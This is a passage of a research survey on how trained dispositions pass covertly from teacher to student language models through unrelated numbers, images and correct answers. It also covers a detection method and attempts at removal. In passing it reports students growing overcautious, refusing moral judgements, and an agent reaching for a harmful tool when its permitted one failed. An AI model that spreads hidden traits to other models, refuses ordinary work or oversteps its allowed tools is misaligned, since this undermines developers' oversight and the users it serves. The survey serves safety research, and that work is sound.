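Nief and colleagues varied the rank and found that preferences pass best at intermediate ranks. The original Qwen2.5-7B model's rate for owls was 1.3%. After training on numbers from an owl-loving teacher, it was 10.9% at rank 8, 21.4% at rank 64 and 2.1% at rank 256. The best rank depends on the animal, and for cats it was 8. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared. Plausibly, a small update can't encode the teacher's digit patterns directly, so it shifts the model towards the animal as a shortcut,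 while a larger update can encode the patterns without that shift.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. Qwen's standard prompt identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. Students trained with this prompt on numbers from a cat-loving teacher named cats in 39.0% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 1.0% when the test prompt identified the model as ChatGPT. Switching off the LoRA update only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect, and switching it on only there restored most of it. A test can therefore miss a trait if its system prompt differs from the one used in training.

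Neither finding contradicts the steering-vector account. Below rank 64, the strongest component of the LoRA update alone produced most of the effect, as expected if the student learns one direction. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3. But their explanation of why only some animal preferences transfer looks incomplete, since a preference that fails to transfer at rank 8 may transfer at rank 64.

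The two studies conflict over the optimiser. Blank and colleagues found that plain stochastic gradient descent, which uses one step size for all weights, does not pass on the preference, even when the student fits the numbers about as well. They trace this to a small share of LoRA weights with very large gradients, which outweigh the weak signal along $v_{\text{teacher}}$ unless an optimiser such as Adam scales them down. Nief and colleagues report similar transfer with plain gradient descent and with Adam, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this with the same settings. For Llama 3.1, Nief and colleagues saw almost no effect, while Blank and colleagues saw one with LoRA and Adam.

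Both studies show the effect is fragile in open models. Calling it an artefact is a stronger claim, because it implies the effect would vanish with a different training method. Cloud and colleagues' strongest results came from OpenAI's service, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether that service uses LoRA. Results from a multimodal model also count against the claim.

### Preferences passed through pictures of shapes

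*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) tested whether a preference can pass through image–text data unrelated to it. The study used four open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters: three Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal.

They first gave a teacher model a preference by fine-tuning it on 2,000 pairs of animal photographs, with questions such as which picture it would use as a logo. The correct answer was always the target animal, such as the panda. A control teacher was trained on the same pairs and questions, but the panda was the correct answer only half the time.

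Both teachers then looked at pictures of one to eight coloured shapes. They had to count the shapes and write eight two-digit numbers from a range that depended on the count, such as 25 to 49 for three or four shapes. They needed the picture to find the range but could choose any numbers within it. Hatami and colleagues kept only pictures for which both teachers had counted correctly and followed the format, then trained one student on each teacher's numbers for the same 8,000 pictures. The two sets of numbers were similar. In one check with lions, the teachers had written the same number in 69% of positions.

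In the test, each student saw six animals and picked one. The size of the transfer is the difference in how often the two students chose the target. The largest difference was 9.9 points (95% confidence interval 7.8 to 12.1), for pandas with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where the control student chose the panda 30.5% of the time and the other student 40.4%. When the teachers sampled their numbers at random instead of always writing the most likely one, the difference for pandas fell to 1.6 points. The 7-billion-parameter model's largest difference was 6.0 points, for dolphins.

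Only a small part of the teacher's preference reached the student. In the runs with random sampling, the lion teacher chose lions 88 points more often than its control, while its student chose them only 5.3 points more often than the control student. The students could still identify the animals almost perfectly when asked, so the training had changed their choices without impairing their ability to recognize the animals.

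The transfer for pandas grew with the amount of data at every step, from 3.2 points with 512 pictures to 9.9 points with 8,000. Hatami and colleagues explain this as an accumulation. If each example moves the student slightly towards the teacher, then *N* examples move it by about the sum:

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S^{(N)} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_{S,i}$$

This grows only while the new examples keep pointing the same way. In three other combinations of model and animal, more data did not consistently strengthen the transfer. All students made ten passes through their data, so those with more pictures also trained for more steps, and the study can't separate the effect of more pictures from that of more training.

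Hatami and colleagues also tested preferences about people's faces, which are closer to a social judgement. They trained teachers to choose portraits with a beard, headwear, opaque glasses, an open mouth or a lot of hair for purposes such as a fictional profile. Students of the 2-billion-parameter model chose such faces 1.3 to 3.5 points more often than control students, but some of these differences could be chance.

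The student's wording changed as well. The researchers asked the models to explain their choices, removed the animal names and compared the students' remaining words with the teacher's. In the 334 cases where the teacher and both students chose the same picture, the panda student's explanation was closer to the teacher's in 168 and the control student's in 71, with 95 ties. Neither student had seen any of its teacher's explanations. The overlap in words was low, at 14.5% for the panda student and 8.8% for the control, so this is a slight resemblance in phrasing and little evidence of how the models reach their choices.

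### A trait learned from text that alters pictures

In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text alone can change how a multimodal model handles images. They used Qwen3-VL-8B as both teacher and student. They gave each teacher a prompt about one of 35 traits, including animals, colours, patterns and art styles, and had it write 100,000 lists of numbers. The student's training used no images and left the vision encoder unchanged.

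To look for an effect, they compared the language model's internal representations of images before and after training. Let $d_t$ be the difference between the original model's average representation of, say, cat photos and of other animal photos. They showed the student 160 unrelated pictures, such as clouds and landscapes, and measured how far its average representation had moved along $d_t$:

$$\text{shift}_t = \frac{(\bar h_{\text{student}} - \bar h_{\text{original}})\cdot d_t}{\|d_t\|^2}$$

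A shift of 100% would mean that the unrelated pictures had moved the whole distance towards cats. Of 56 students, 53 moved towards their trait. The average shift was 5.4% for animals and colours, 9.0% for art styles and 23.8% for patterns. Students of a teacher without a trait stayed close to zero. With only 10,000 lists, the shift for animals and colours was 0.8%. All 18 students trained from Molmo2, with Molmo2 as the teacher, showed the same effect, but their average shift was smaller, at 2.9%.

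These shifts affected the students' answers about images. The team showed them series of pictures that gradually become clearer, such as a cat photo that fades into an owl photo. In 26 of 30 cases, students named their own trait earlier in the series than students with other traits did. This is the multimodal result closest to a changed judgement about an image.

Qwen3-VL also serves as the text encoder of the image generator Qwen-Image, converting the user's request into vectors for the generator. Amjith and colleagues replaced Qwen3-VL with a student, left the generator unchanged, and compared the resulting pictures with those from the original encoder.

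| Student's trait | Request | Change in share of pictures with the trait, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | "My favorite cute creature." | +8.9 | 3.7 to 14.6 |
| Owl | "A creature of the night." | +7.9 | 2.1 to 15.2 |
| Leopard | "A spotted animal." | +9.4 | 2.6 to 16.7 |
| Tiger | "A predator." | +4.2 | 0.5 to 8.3 |
| Colours | nine requests, such as "A rose." | +0.6 | 0.1 to 1.6 |
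| Art styles | 16 scenes | +0.8 | 0.0 to 2.0 |
| Patterns | 16 scenes | −1.6 | −3.1 to −0.4 |

So a trait learned from numbers can alter images, but mainly when the trait concerns an animal. This seems to be because the student adds much the same vector to every token, as the steering-vector account would predict. Adding that vector to the original model raised the share of cat pictures by 7.2 points, compared with 5.3 for the cat students. The generator chooses an animal based on the whole request, so a small change to every word can alter the choice. But it takes a dress's colour almost entirely from the word "dress", so small changes across the whole sentence barely affect the colour.

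The team also fine-tuned two cat students in full, without LoRA. On the request "My favorite animal.", their share of cat pictures rose by 21.4 points, compared with 9.9 for LoRA students. This is the clearest evidence against the claim that subliminal learning is only a LoRA artefact, but it comes from a single trait and request. These students also trained on ten times as many number lists as those in the two text-only studies, so the amount of data may explain why the results disagree with those studies.

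The results on sentiment matter more for the transfer of values, because a value is mostly an attitude. Some teachers were prompted to hate their trait, yet their students' image representations moved towards it about as far as those of students whose teachers loved it. When asked which animal they loved, students of cat-hating teachers named a cat in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of cat-loving teachers (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). The teacher's attitude did make a difference for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it. The teacher's topic therefore passes to students more dependably than the teacher's attitude to it.

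Amjith and colleagues also found a way to detect such traits without the training data. They compared a student's LoRA update with the original model's internal directions for 12,688 English words. For all 30 students of the six main animals and colours, the trait was among the ten best-matching words, and for 24 it was the best match. For students whose teachers hated something, negative words such as "coward" matched best, so some of the attitude reaches the weights even when it doesn't appear in the answers. The method needs the weights of both the student and the model it started from, which open developers often publish.

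### What an open student can inherit from a GPT teacher

LLaVA started from Vicuna and CLIP, and Molmo from OLMo or Qwen2. Neither shares starting weights with GPT-4, and the same is true of open models trained on GPT outputs in general. The theorem doesn't cover such pairs, and the failed transfers between unrelated models suggest that hidden signals of this kind mostly don't pass between such models. A dataset of correct object counts from GPT-4o is therefore unlikely to pass on GPT-4o's moral leanings to a Qwen student. This conclusion is only probable because the tests behind it used a few pairs of small models and simple preferences.

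Subliminal learning is a more realistic concern among open models. Suppose a developer fine-tunes Qwen2.5-VL on GPT captions and it learns to describe strangers' moods, as the captions do. If that model then writes training data for a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-VL, teacher and student have the same origin. Filtering out every sentence about moods might not stop the student from picking up the habit. Nobody has tested this sequence, but reuse of this kind is common enough. The judge that Lin, Hu and colleagues built from Llama-3.2-11B learned from its own outputs over four rounds. Models in the same family don't always have the same origin, though. Lin, Liu and colleagues' reasoning data went from a large Qwen3-VL model to smaller ones, which can't have the same starting weights because they differ in size.

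Most GPT-written training data, unlike a filtered list of numbers, is also full of word choices that any student model can learn to imitate, whatever its starting weights. Dispositions can pass between model families through ordinary captions, explanations and advice.

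## Dispositions and biases carried by ordinary answers

Several studies have tested what a student model learns from the ordinary, correct answers of a teacher from another model family. The earliest found that the student learned the teacher's style much more readily than the teacher's knowledge.

### Copying ChatGPT's style

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's replies. Over half of the data came from ShareGPT, the website that also supplied Vicuna's conversations. Crowd workers compared the fine-tuned models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

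But on benchmarks of general knowledge, facts from Wikipedia and programming, the students did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse, however much ChatGPT text they trained on. In one example, ChatGPT and a student both explain how one machine-learning method improves on another. Both answers give an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct, while everything in the student's list is wrong.

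Narrow imitation worked much better. After training on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers about Wikipedia facts, a student came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions. Gudibande and colleagues also report that students took on ChatGPT's style on safety and toxicity. This fits the other results, because tone and caution appear in nearly every reply, while a given fact may appear once or never. A disposition that affects most of a teacher's answers should therefore be relatively easy to copy.

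Later work changed the conclusion about ability. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) write that training on a strong teacher's written reasoning had become the standard way to build capable small models by 2025. They had one teacher model answer the same prompts with and without reasoning, and found that the reasoning was worth the extra compute only on open-ended tasks and for student models with at least 7 billion parameters.

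A correct answer from a strong teacher may be of little use to a particular student model. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that models with up to 3 billion parameters often learn more from short, simple reasoning than from a strong teacher's long solutions. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests whether a correct solution suits a student by giving the student part of it and counting how often it can finish the problem.

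### Two teachers that give the same correct answers

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested whether a teacher's correct answers also pass on a disposition to students trained on them. They made two versions of one teacher that differed in how readily they accepted a risk of harming people. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen trained students from other base models on the answers. They call the resulting shift in the students imprinting. The study used only text, and its teachers were deliberately altered versions of two open-weights models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, rather than GPT models.

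The researchers altered the teachers using 22 short scenarios, each with two possible endings. In one, a change carries a two percent chance of injury. The harm-avoiding teacher learned to delay the change until the risk was gone, while the harm-accepting teacher learned to treat two percent as low enough. During this training, the researchers added a disturbance that pushed the model's internal state towards the opposite ending, to make the learned preference more resistant to pressure.

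They also trained a control teacher on 22 scenarios of the same form about neutral matters, such as whether to record distances in metres or feet. This was necessary because the format of the training data alone had changed the model's choices in an earlier pilot. Teachers in that pilot learned to agree or disagree with statements, and a control trained on statements unrelated to safety or personality still showed 68% of the shift towards accepting harm when it answered directly. The new control teacher's harm avoidance did not differ significantly from that of the unaltered model.

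Tang and Yen measured the disposition with ManagerBench, in which a model plays an agent running an operation. In each scenario, it can advance its goal at a stated risk to people, or avoid the risk and make less progress. Harm avoidance is the share of scenarios where it avoids the risk. Unaltered Qwen3-32B scored 50.6%, the harm-accepting version 24.9% and the harm-avoiding version 56.3%. Neither altered version's accuracy on knowledge tests changed significantly.

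Tang and Yen built the training data from 16,364 questions. They kept only those that the unaltered teacher, both altered versions and the control each answered correctly at least once, which left 6,943 for the Qwen teachers. Students of different Qwen teachers therefore saw the same questions, and each student trained on its own teacher's correct answers. The data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

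The table gives each student's harm avoidance in percent. The gap is the difference in percentage points between the students of the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers, calculated from unrounded rates.

| Teacher family | Student | Before training | Unaltered teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 45.6 | 31.0 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
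| Qwen3-32B | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 44.7 | 28.1 | 51.5 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 25.0 | 18.9 | 34.2 | 15.2 |
| Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 26.6 | 30.8 | 44.3 | 13.5 |
| Mistral-Small | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 31.0 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 0.3 |
| Mistral-Small | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 16.4 | 6.0 |

The two altered Qwen teachers were 31.4 points apart, so most of that difference carried over to Qwen2.5-7B and Granite, a far larger share than in the earlier experiment on counting shapes. Qwen2.5-7B comes from the same developer as its teacher and tokenizes text the same way, although it can't share the larger model's weights. Granite comes from IBM, so its gap is better evidence that a disposition can pass between model families.

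The headline gaps are somewhat higher than those from repeat runs. Tang and Yen repeated the training with two more random seeds and got gaps of 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite. The gaps had the same direction in all three runs and averaged about 23 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 20 for Granite.

The results are weaker for Mistral, and for Granite there is practically no gap. The altered Mistral teachers were 26.8 points apart, only slightly less than the Qwen teachers, so a smaller difference between teachers can't explain the weaker Mistral results. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause.

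A skill test would not have revealed any of this. Qwen2.5-7B answered 36.5% of held-out science questions correctly before training, 56.0% after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 57.9% after learning from the harm-accepting one.

### What changed in the students

In one example, two versions of a Granite student have to decide whether a delivery company should adopt routes that halve delivery times but carry a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Their answers list much the same benefits and risks. The student of the harm-accepting teacher adopts the routes, partly because leading organisations already accept such risks. The student of the harm-avoiding teacher rejects them, calling even a 5% chance a significant ethical concern.

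The harm-accepting teacher had learned from one of the 22 scenarios to treat a common industry practice as justified because it was common. The student never saw that scenario, so the student's appeal to what other organisations do may have come from the teacher through answers about science. A single example can't establish that, but it shows that a student's stated reasons can change along with its choice.

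The harm-avoiding students also learned some general caution, since they became more cautious even where nobody was at risk. ManagerBench includes scenarios in which only property could be damaged and the sensible choice is to go ahead. Qwen2.5-7B went ahead in 93.5% of these scenarios before training and 85.4% after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher.

Refusals followed no consistent pattern. Tang and Yen gave the students harmful requests from two benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, and the students of the harm-avoiding teacher did not reliably refuse more often. But the altered teachers had not refused such requests at significantly different rates from the unaltered ones. The result shows that a change in harm avoidance doesn't automatically change refusals, but it doesn't show whether students would pick up their teachers' refusal habits if the teachers differed in them.

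Another test used an agent whose permitted tool kept failing while a harmful alternative was available. When the alternative had an openly harmful name, Granite used it in 74.6% of scenarios after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and in 67.9% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. This difference largely disappears if unfinished scenarios count as failures, so it is weaker evidence than the ManagerBench results.

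A developer who picks a GPT model as a teacher hasn't trained it to accept harm, so the gap between the altered teachers is a poor guide to how large an effect to expect. The students of the two unaltered teachers are closer to the ordinary case. Qwen3-32B scored 50.6% on harm avoidance and Mistral-Small 36.8%. All three students scored 14 to 19 points higher after learning from Qwen than after learning from Mistral.

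Tang and Yen did not design the study for this comparison. The two families' answers also differ in length and style, and possibly in which questions passed the filter, and any of these differences could affect the students' choices. Still, the comparison suggests that the choice between two standard teachers can matter about as much as a deliberate alteration. The same experiment would be simple to run with a GPT teacher, and adding images would bring it closer to how developers train multimodal students.

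### When the teacher only scores the student's answers

In ordinary distillation the student imitates text that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation the student writes its own answers, and the teacher supplies only the probability it would have given to each token. With *q* for the student's probabilities and *p* for the teacher's, as before, the student minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\log q(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x)\big]$$

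This is the KL divergence with the student and teacher swapped. It is large when the student generates text to which the teacher assigns low probability.

Suppose the student gives the word "rather" a probability of 0.10 at some point in a physics answer, and then writes it. If the teacher's probability is 0.20, the term in brackets is log(0.10/0.20) = −0.69, and training tends to make the word more likely there. If the teacher's probability is 0.05, the term is +0.69, and training tends to make the word less likely. Two teachers can therefore push a student in opposite directions even though neither wrote any of its training data.

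Tang and Yen applied this method to Qwen2.5-7B and Granite with the same 6,943 questions and averaged the results over three runs. Harm avoidance was 28.4% for the Qwen2.5-7B students scored by the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% for those scored by the harm-avoiding one. For Granite, the figures were 33.4% and 42.5%.

These gaps of 7.4 and 9.1 points are much smaller than the gaps from training on the teachers' text. Tang and Yen used a learning rate ten times lower here and did not tune it, so the comparison doesn't show that scoring is safer.

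In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to give unsafe or untruthful responses in one narrow area, such as medical advice, and then had them teach students on harmless prompts. They found the opposite order, with students picking up more of the bad behaviour when the teacher scored their answers than when they imitated the teacher's text. But each student started from the same model as its teacher, so the result may not apply when the two come from different model families.

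Askin and colleagues also separated the teacher's influence from that of the data. The choice of data affected how much bad behaviour the student learned, while the teacher determined where it appeared. The bad behaviour spread more to requests of the same type than to requests on the same topic, so a student whose teacher gave bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write bad medical summaries. A test of a student's dispositions should therefore include several types of request as well as several topics.

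A developer can't use a closed GPT model in this way if it returns only text. Developers can work around a difference in vocabulary, though. Granite and Qwen3-32B split text into different tokens, so Tang and Yen compared probabilities over the shortest stretches of text that began and ended at a token boundary for both models.

### Attempts to remove the disposition

Tang and Yen found divergence tokens between the two altered teachers at about 2% of positions in their answers. None of the forty most frequent was related to harm or safety. The words with the sharpest contrast included "spread" and "rather" in the harm-accepting teacher's answers, and "hold" and "alone" in the harm-avoiding teacher's.

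Leaving these positions, 2% of the total, out of the training loss cut the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of other positions, chosen at random, did not reduce the gap for Granite and barely changed it for Qwen2.5-7B. The 2% therefore account for a good part of the effect, but not all of it.

Masking is also hard to apply because a divergence token is defined by comparison with a second teacher. Tang and Yen had two versions of the same model that differed in one known respect, and they could read both models' predictions at every position. A developer with a file of GPT captions has no second version of GPT to compare and can't read the model's predictions.

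**Rewriting.** A teacher's habits can still pass to a student after another model paraphrases the teacher's answers. Tang and Yen used the three original student models as rewriters and trained each student on each rewriter's version. In all nine combinations, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher remained more harm-avoiding than the student of the harm-accepting one.

A rewriter can also act as a second teacher. When Ministral rewrote the answers, Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance fell 10.1 points below its original level, even when the answers came from the harm-avoiding teacher. When Granite rewrote the same teacher's answers, harm avoidance rose by 11.4 points. The language model that turned Molmo's spoken image descriptions into captions could also have acted as a second teacher, although nobody has tested that.

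The paraphrases may not have changed the answers enough. In answers rewritten by Qwen2.5-7B, more than 90% of the words from divergence positions still appeared in the text, although common words such as "the" would remain in almost any paraphrase. About two-thirds of them were also divergence tokens in the new text. A rewriter that solved the problem again in its own way might remove more of the disposition, but the new answer would then contain little from the original teacher.

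**Further safety training.** Tang and Yen also tried to correct students after distillation. They compared ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 responses from a public safety dataset with DPO, the preference method introduced earlier, on pairs of better and worse responses from the same dataset. A targeted version of DPO used 5,000 pairs modelled on ManagerBench's dilemmas. The table shows harm avoidance, in percent, for students of the unaltered and harm-accepting Qwen teachers.

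| Student | Further training | Unaltered teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 45.6 | 31.0 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Safety fine-tuning | 3.1 | 3.5 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General DPO | 52.1 | 39.3 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Targeted DPO | 54.0 | 38.9 | 15.0 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 44.7 | 28.1 | 16.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Safety fine-tuning | 7.6 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
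| Granite-4.1-8B | General DPO | 72.5 | 65.5 | 7.0 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Targeted DPO | 62.6 | 55.0 | 7.6 |

The fine-tuning nearly eliminated the difference between students, but only by making all of them accept almost any risk. It also raised their compliance with HarmBench's harmful requests to 60% or more and lowered their accuracy on science questions by 13 to 27 points, so it seems to have damaged the models in general.

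Both forms of DPO raised harm avoidance. They more than halved the difference between the two teachers' students for Granite but left it nearly unchanged for Qwen2.5-7B. After general DPO, the Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-accepting teacher complied with 4% of HarmBench's requests, compared with 7% for the student of the unaltered teacher. A developer who checked only refusals would have judged the harm-accepting teacher's student safer, although it was still 12.8 points less harm-avoiding.

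Changing the data before training worked better. When Tang and Yen replaced half of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the unaltered teacher's, Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance rose from 31.0% to 47.4%, about the level of a student trained only on the unaltered teacher's answers. Granite needed three-quarters of the answers replaced. Neither student became significantly less accurate. A developer of a multimodal model could also mix captions from several teachers, though the result would be a blend of the teachers' dispositions rather than neutral.

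It is unclear what the students learn from these answers. The effect passes between model families and persists after paraphrasing, which suggests it depends partly on ordinary features of the text, such as how an answer weighs considerations or how firmly it concludes. But nobody has shown which features matter, and the most affected words look harmless. Captions may well carry more of a teacher's disposition than science answers do, because a caption involves a choice in almost every phrase, while a worked solution, as Tang and Yen point out, leaves the writer few choices.

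### Bias, toxicity and privacy in distilled reasoning models

Imprinting concerns one disposition under controlled conditions. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) looked more broadly, comparing released models distilled from reasoning teachers with ordinary assistant models of the same families. The distilled models included a small Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from its R1 reasoning model. All the models tested were open text models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

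| Measure, averaged over models | Ordinary assistants | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped answers under a neutral prompt | 4.91% | 10.50% |
| Stereotyped answers under a prompt that encourages bias against no particular group | 1.82% | 8.75% |
| Toxicity score under a neutral prompt | 17.72% | 20.28% |
| Correct verdicts on short moral scenarios | 59.14% | 52.49% |
| Refusals to judge those scenarios | 0.52% | 32.00% |
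| Leaks of personal data after three examples of leaking | 96.53% | 49.70% |
| Leaks of personal data after three examples of refusing | 22.36% | 5.12% |
| Refusals to answer questions about events after the training cutoff | 24.52% | 8.15% |

In the stereotyping test, models responded to statements about social groups, and a judge model checked each response for stereotypes. Under a neutral prompt, the distilled models expressed stereotypes more than twice as often as the ordinary ones, while their toxicity was only slightly higher. When the prompt forbade toxic language, the distilled and ordinary models were almost level, at 13.77% and 13.46%.

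The distilled models protected privacy better in a test where the prompt contained personal details of five people, such as email addresses and card numbers, followed by a request for one of those details. They refused more often and so leaked less. Their greater readiness to refuse may also explain why they declined to judge almost a third of ordinary moral scenarios. But distillation made them refuse less often when asked about events they could not know about.

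These results don't show that the students inherited their stereotypes from a teacher. Kini and colleagues' comparison doesn't include the teachers' own scores or matching students trained on another teacher's outputs. The baseline is also imperfect. DeepSeek built its 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model from a mathematics version of Qwen2.5, not from the assistant model in the comparison, so the distilled model may never have had some of the safeguards it lacks.

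Other ways of training reasoning models had larger effects on some measures. Toxicity under a neutral prompt reached 41.93% in models fine-tuned on written reasoning and 31.37% in models trained by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning models also gave the most stereotyped answers, at 14.40%. Fine-tuning and distillation overlap here, since another model often writes the reasoning used for fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning results suggest that stereotyping can increase without a biased teacher.

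Kini and colleagues suspect that the underlying cause is how far training moves a model's output from the original assistant's, which they measured by KL divergence in models with 1.5 billion parameters. The size of the shift is only a rough guide to the rise in toxicity. On the toxicity prompts with a neutral instruction, the distilled model moved slightly further than the one trained by reinforcement learning (357 compared with 346), yet distilled models as a group showed a much smaller rise in toxicity.

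### How a student loses its teacher's safeguards

A student model can copy a fault that appears in many of its teacher's answers and still miss a safeguard that the teacher rarely uses. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (Shubham, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for this: the training data may contain few examples involving ethics or truthfulness, and a small student tends to use its limited capacity for the most common patterns.

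A little arithmetic shows how weak the pressure to learn a rare safeguard can be. If a share ρ of the training examples calls for it, the average loss is

$$L = (1-\rho)\,L_{\text{common}} + \rho\,L_{\text{rare}}$$

If rare examples make up a fraction ρ = 0.001 of the data, halving the loss on them from 2 to 1 lowers the average loss by 0.001. The student could gain as much by lowering its average loss on the other examples by about 0.001. With ρ = 0, as in a dataset of science answers without refusals, the loss does nothing to preserve refusals, and any change in them is a side effect of learning something else.

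Tang and Yen found such side effects in both directions. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 34.1% of SORRY-Bench's harmful requests before distillation and with 40.7 to 48.9% afterwards, depending on the teacher. The Qwen teachers complied with only about 30%, so the student's rate moved away from theirs. Granite and Ministral complied less often after training on the same answers.

Wang notes that a student model may keep its teacher's refusal phrasing, and even a similar overall safety score, while becoming easier to trick or worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A polite refusal in GPT's style is therefore weak evidence that a multimodal student refuses the same requests as GPT.

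Shubham and colleagues also tried to restore lost safeguards without access to the original training data. They used pairs of good and bad answers, together with substitute text that represents the skills the student should keep. Starting from the distilled weights $\theta_0$, the repaired weights are approximately

$$\theta \approx \theta_0 - \beta\,(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{pref}}(\theta_0)$$

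Here $L_{\text{pref}}$ falls as the model favours the good answers more, β sets the size of the repair, and λ keeps the calculation stable. *G* measures how strongly each change in the weights would alter the model's output on the substitute text. Multiplying by the inverse shrinks the changes that would most disturb existing skills and preserves more of the others.

In student models with 120 to 760 million parameters, distilled from the largest GPT-2 model, the repair improved a log-odds measure of ethical preference by 5.3 to 8.6% and of truthfulness by 1.6 to 4.8%. Perplexity, the measure of remaining skill, worsened by at most 1.6%. The gains are modest, and log-odds can improve without changing which answer the model would give. It is uncertain whether the method would restore a safeguard in current multimodal systems, whose language models are far larger than GPT-2.

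## How open multimodal models score on moral and social tests

If ordinary training data passes on a teacher model's dispositions, open models trained on GPT's captions and answers should judge pictures much as GPT models do. Tang and Yen's results make this plausible, but their student models worked only with text and learned from altered Qwen and Mistral models. Other researchers have asked both GPT models and open models moral and social questions about images, which allows a rough check of whether their judgements are similar.

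### Three moral tasks

The main moral test is *MM-MoralBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared as M3oralBench. It is based on Moral Foundations Theory, which traces people's moral intuitions to six concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. GPT-4o wrote the test's 1,160 scenarios from psychologists' vignettes. Each scenario is shown as a generated picture whose main character speaks in a speech bubble.

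In the first task, judgement, the model classifies the behaviour in a picture as morally wrong or not. Every scenario has a wrong version and an acceptable one, which differ only in the speech bubble. In one acceptable picture, a man on a train says he will take the seat next to a woman. Guessing gives a score of 50%, and so does answering without using the speech bubble, because the model will then tend to give both versions the same answer.

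In the second task, classification, the model names the foundation that the behaviour violates. It chooses from the six foundations and "not morally wrong", so random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time.

In the third task, called response, the model takes the speaker's role and chooses between the wrong line and the acceptable one. Random guessing would again score 50%. Here the question's text includes both lines, so the model doesn't have to read them from the picture.

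### What near-chance scores rule out

In *REVAL*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave these tasks to 26 models as part of a larger benchmark. The table shows accuracy in percent. BLIP-2 is an older open model trained on image–caption pairs, without GPT-written instructions. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 use the same Vicuna language model as LLaVA-1.5.

| Model | Language model | Judgement | Classification | Response |
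|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 50.0 | 14.3 | 50.0 |
| BLIP-2 | OPT-7B | 50.00 | 14.22 | 44.83 |
| BLIP-2 | Flan-T5-XL | 52.63 | 20.17 | 51.55 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Vicuna-13B | 50.13 | 8.79 | 50.43 |
| InstructBLIP | Vicuna-13B | 49.31 | 14.40 | 50.09 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Vicuna-7B | 50.13 | 21.98 | 49.91 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Vicuna-13B | 51.90 | 33.97 | 50.86 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | undisclosed | 73.10 | 68.53 | 60.00 |
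| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 70.99 | 59.91 | 84.48 |

Neither LLaVA model clearly does better than random guessing on judgement or response. Guessing would usually score within two percentage points of 50% on the 2,320 judgement questions and within three points of 50% on the 1,160 response questions.

These scores limit how often LLaVA can agree with GPT-4o. On two-option questions, the rate at which two models disagree is at least the difference between their accuracies. The larger LLaVA can therefore agree with GPT-4o on at most 81% of judgement questions and 66% of response questions. If its errors were unrelated to GPT-4o's, the two would agree about half the time.

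That is good evidence against wholesale copying of GPT-4o's moral choices. It is weaker evidence against copying from the text-only GPT-4 and the 2023 ChatGPT, whose outputs LLaVA was trained on, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test those models.

The larger LLaVA beat chance on classification with 33.97%, but that is only about six points more than a model would score by always answering "care". The way the scores by foundation add up to the overall average implies that care scenarios make up about 28% of the set. BLIP-2 with Flan-T5-XL also beat chance and came close to the smaller LLaVA, so a model can get that far without training on GPT-generated instructions.

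Low ability could still hide a copied value. Suppose a model understands a share *r* of the scenes, judges those exactly as its teacher would, and guesses on the rest. With *a* for the teacher's accuracy, its own accuracy on a two-option task is

$$s = r\,a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-r)$$

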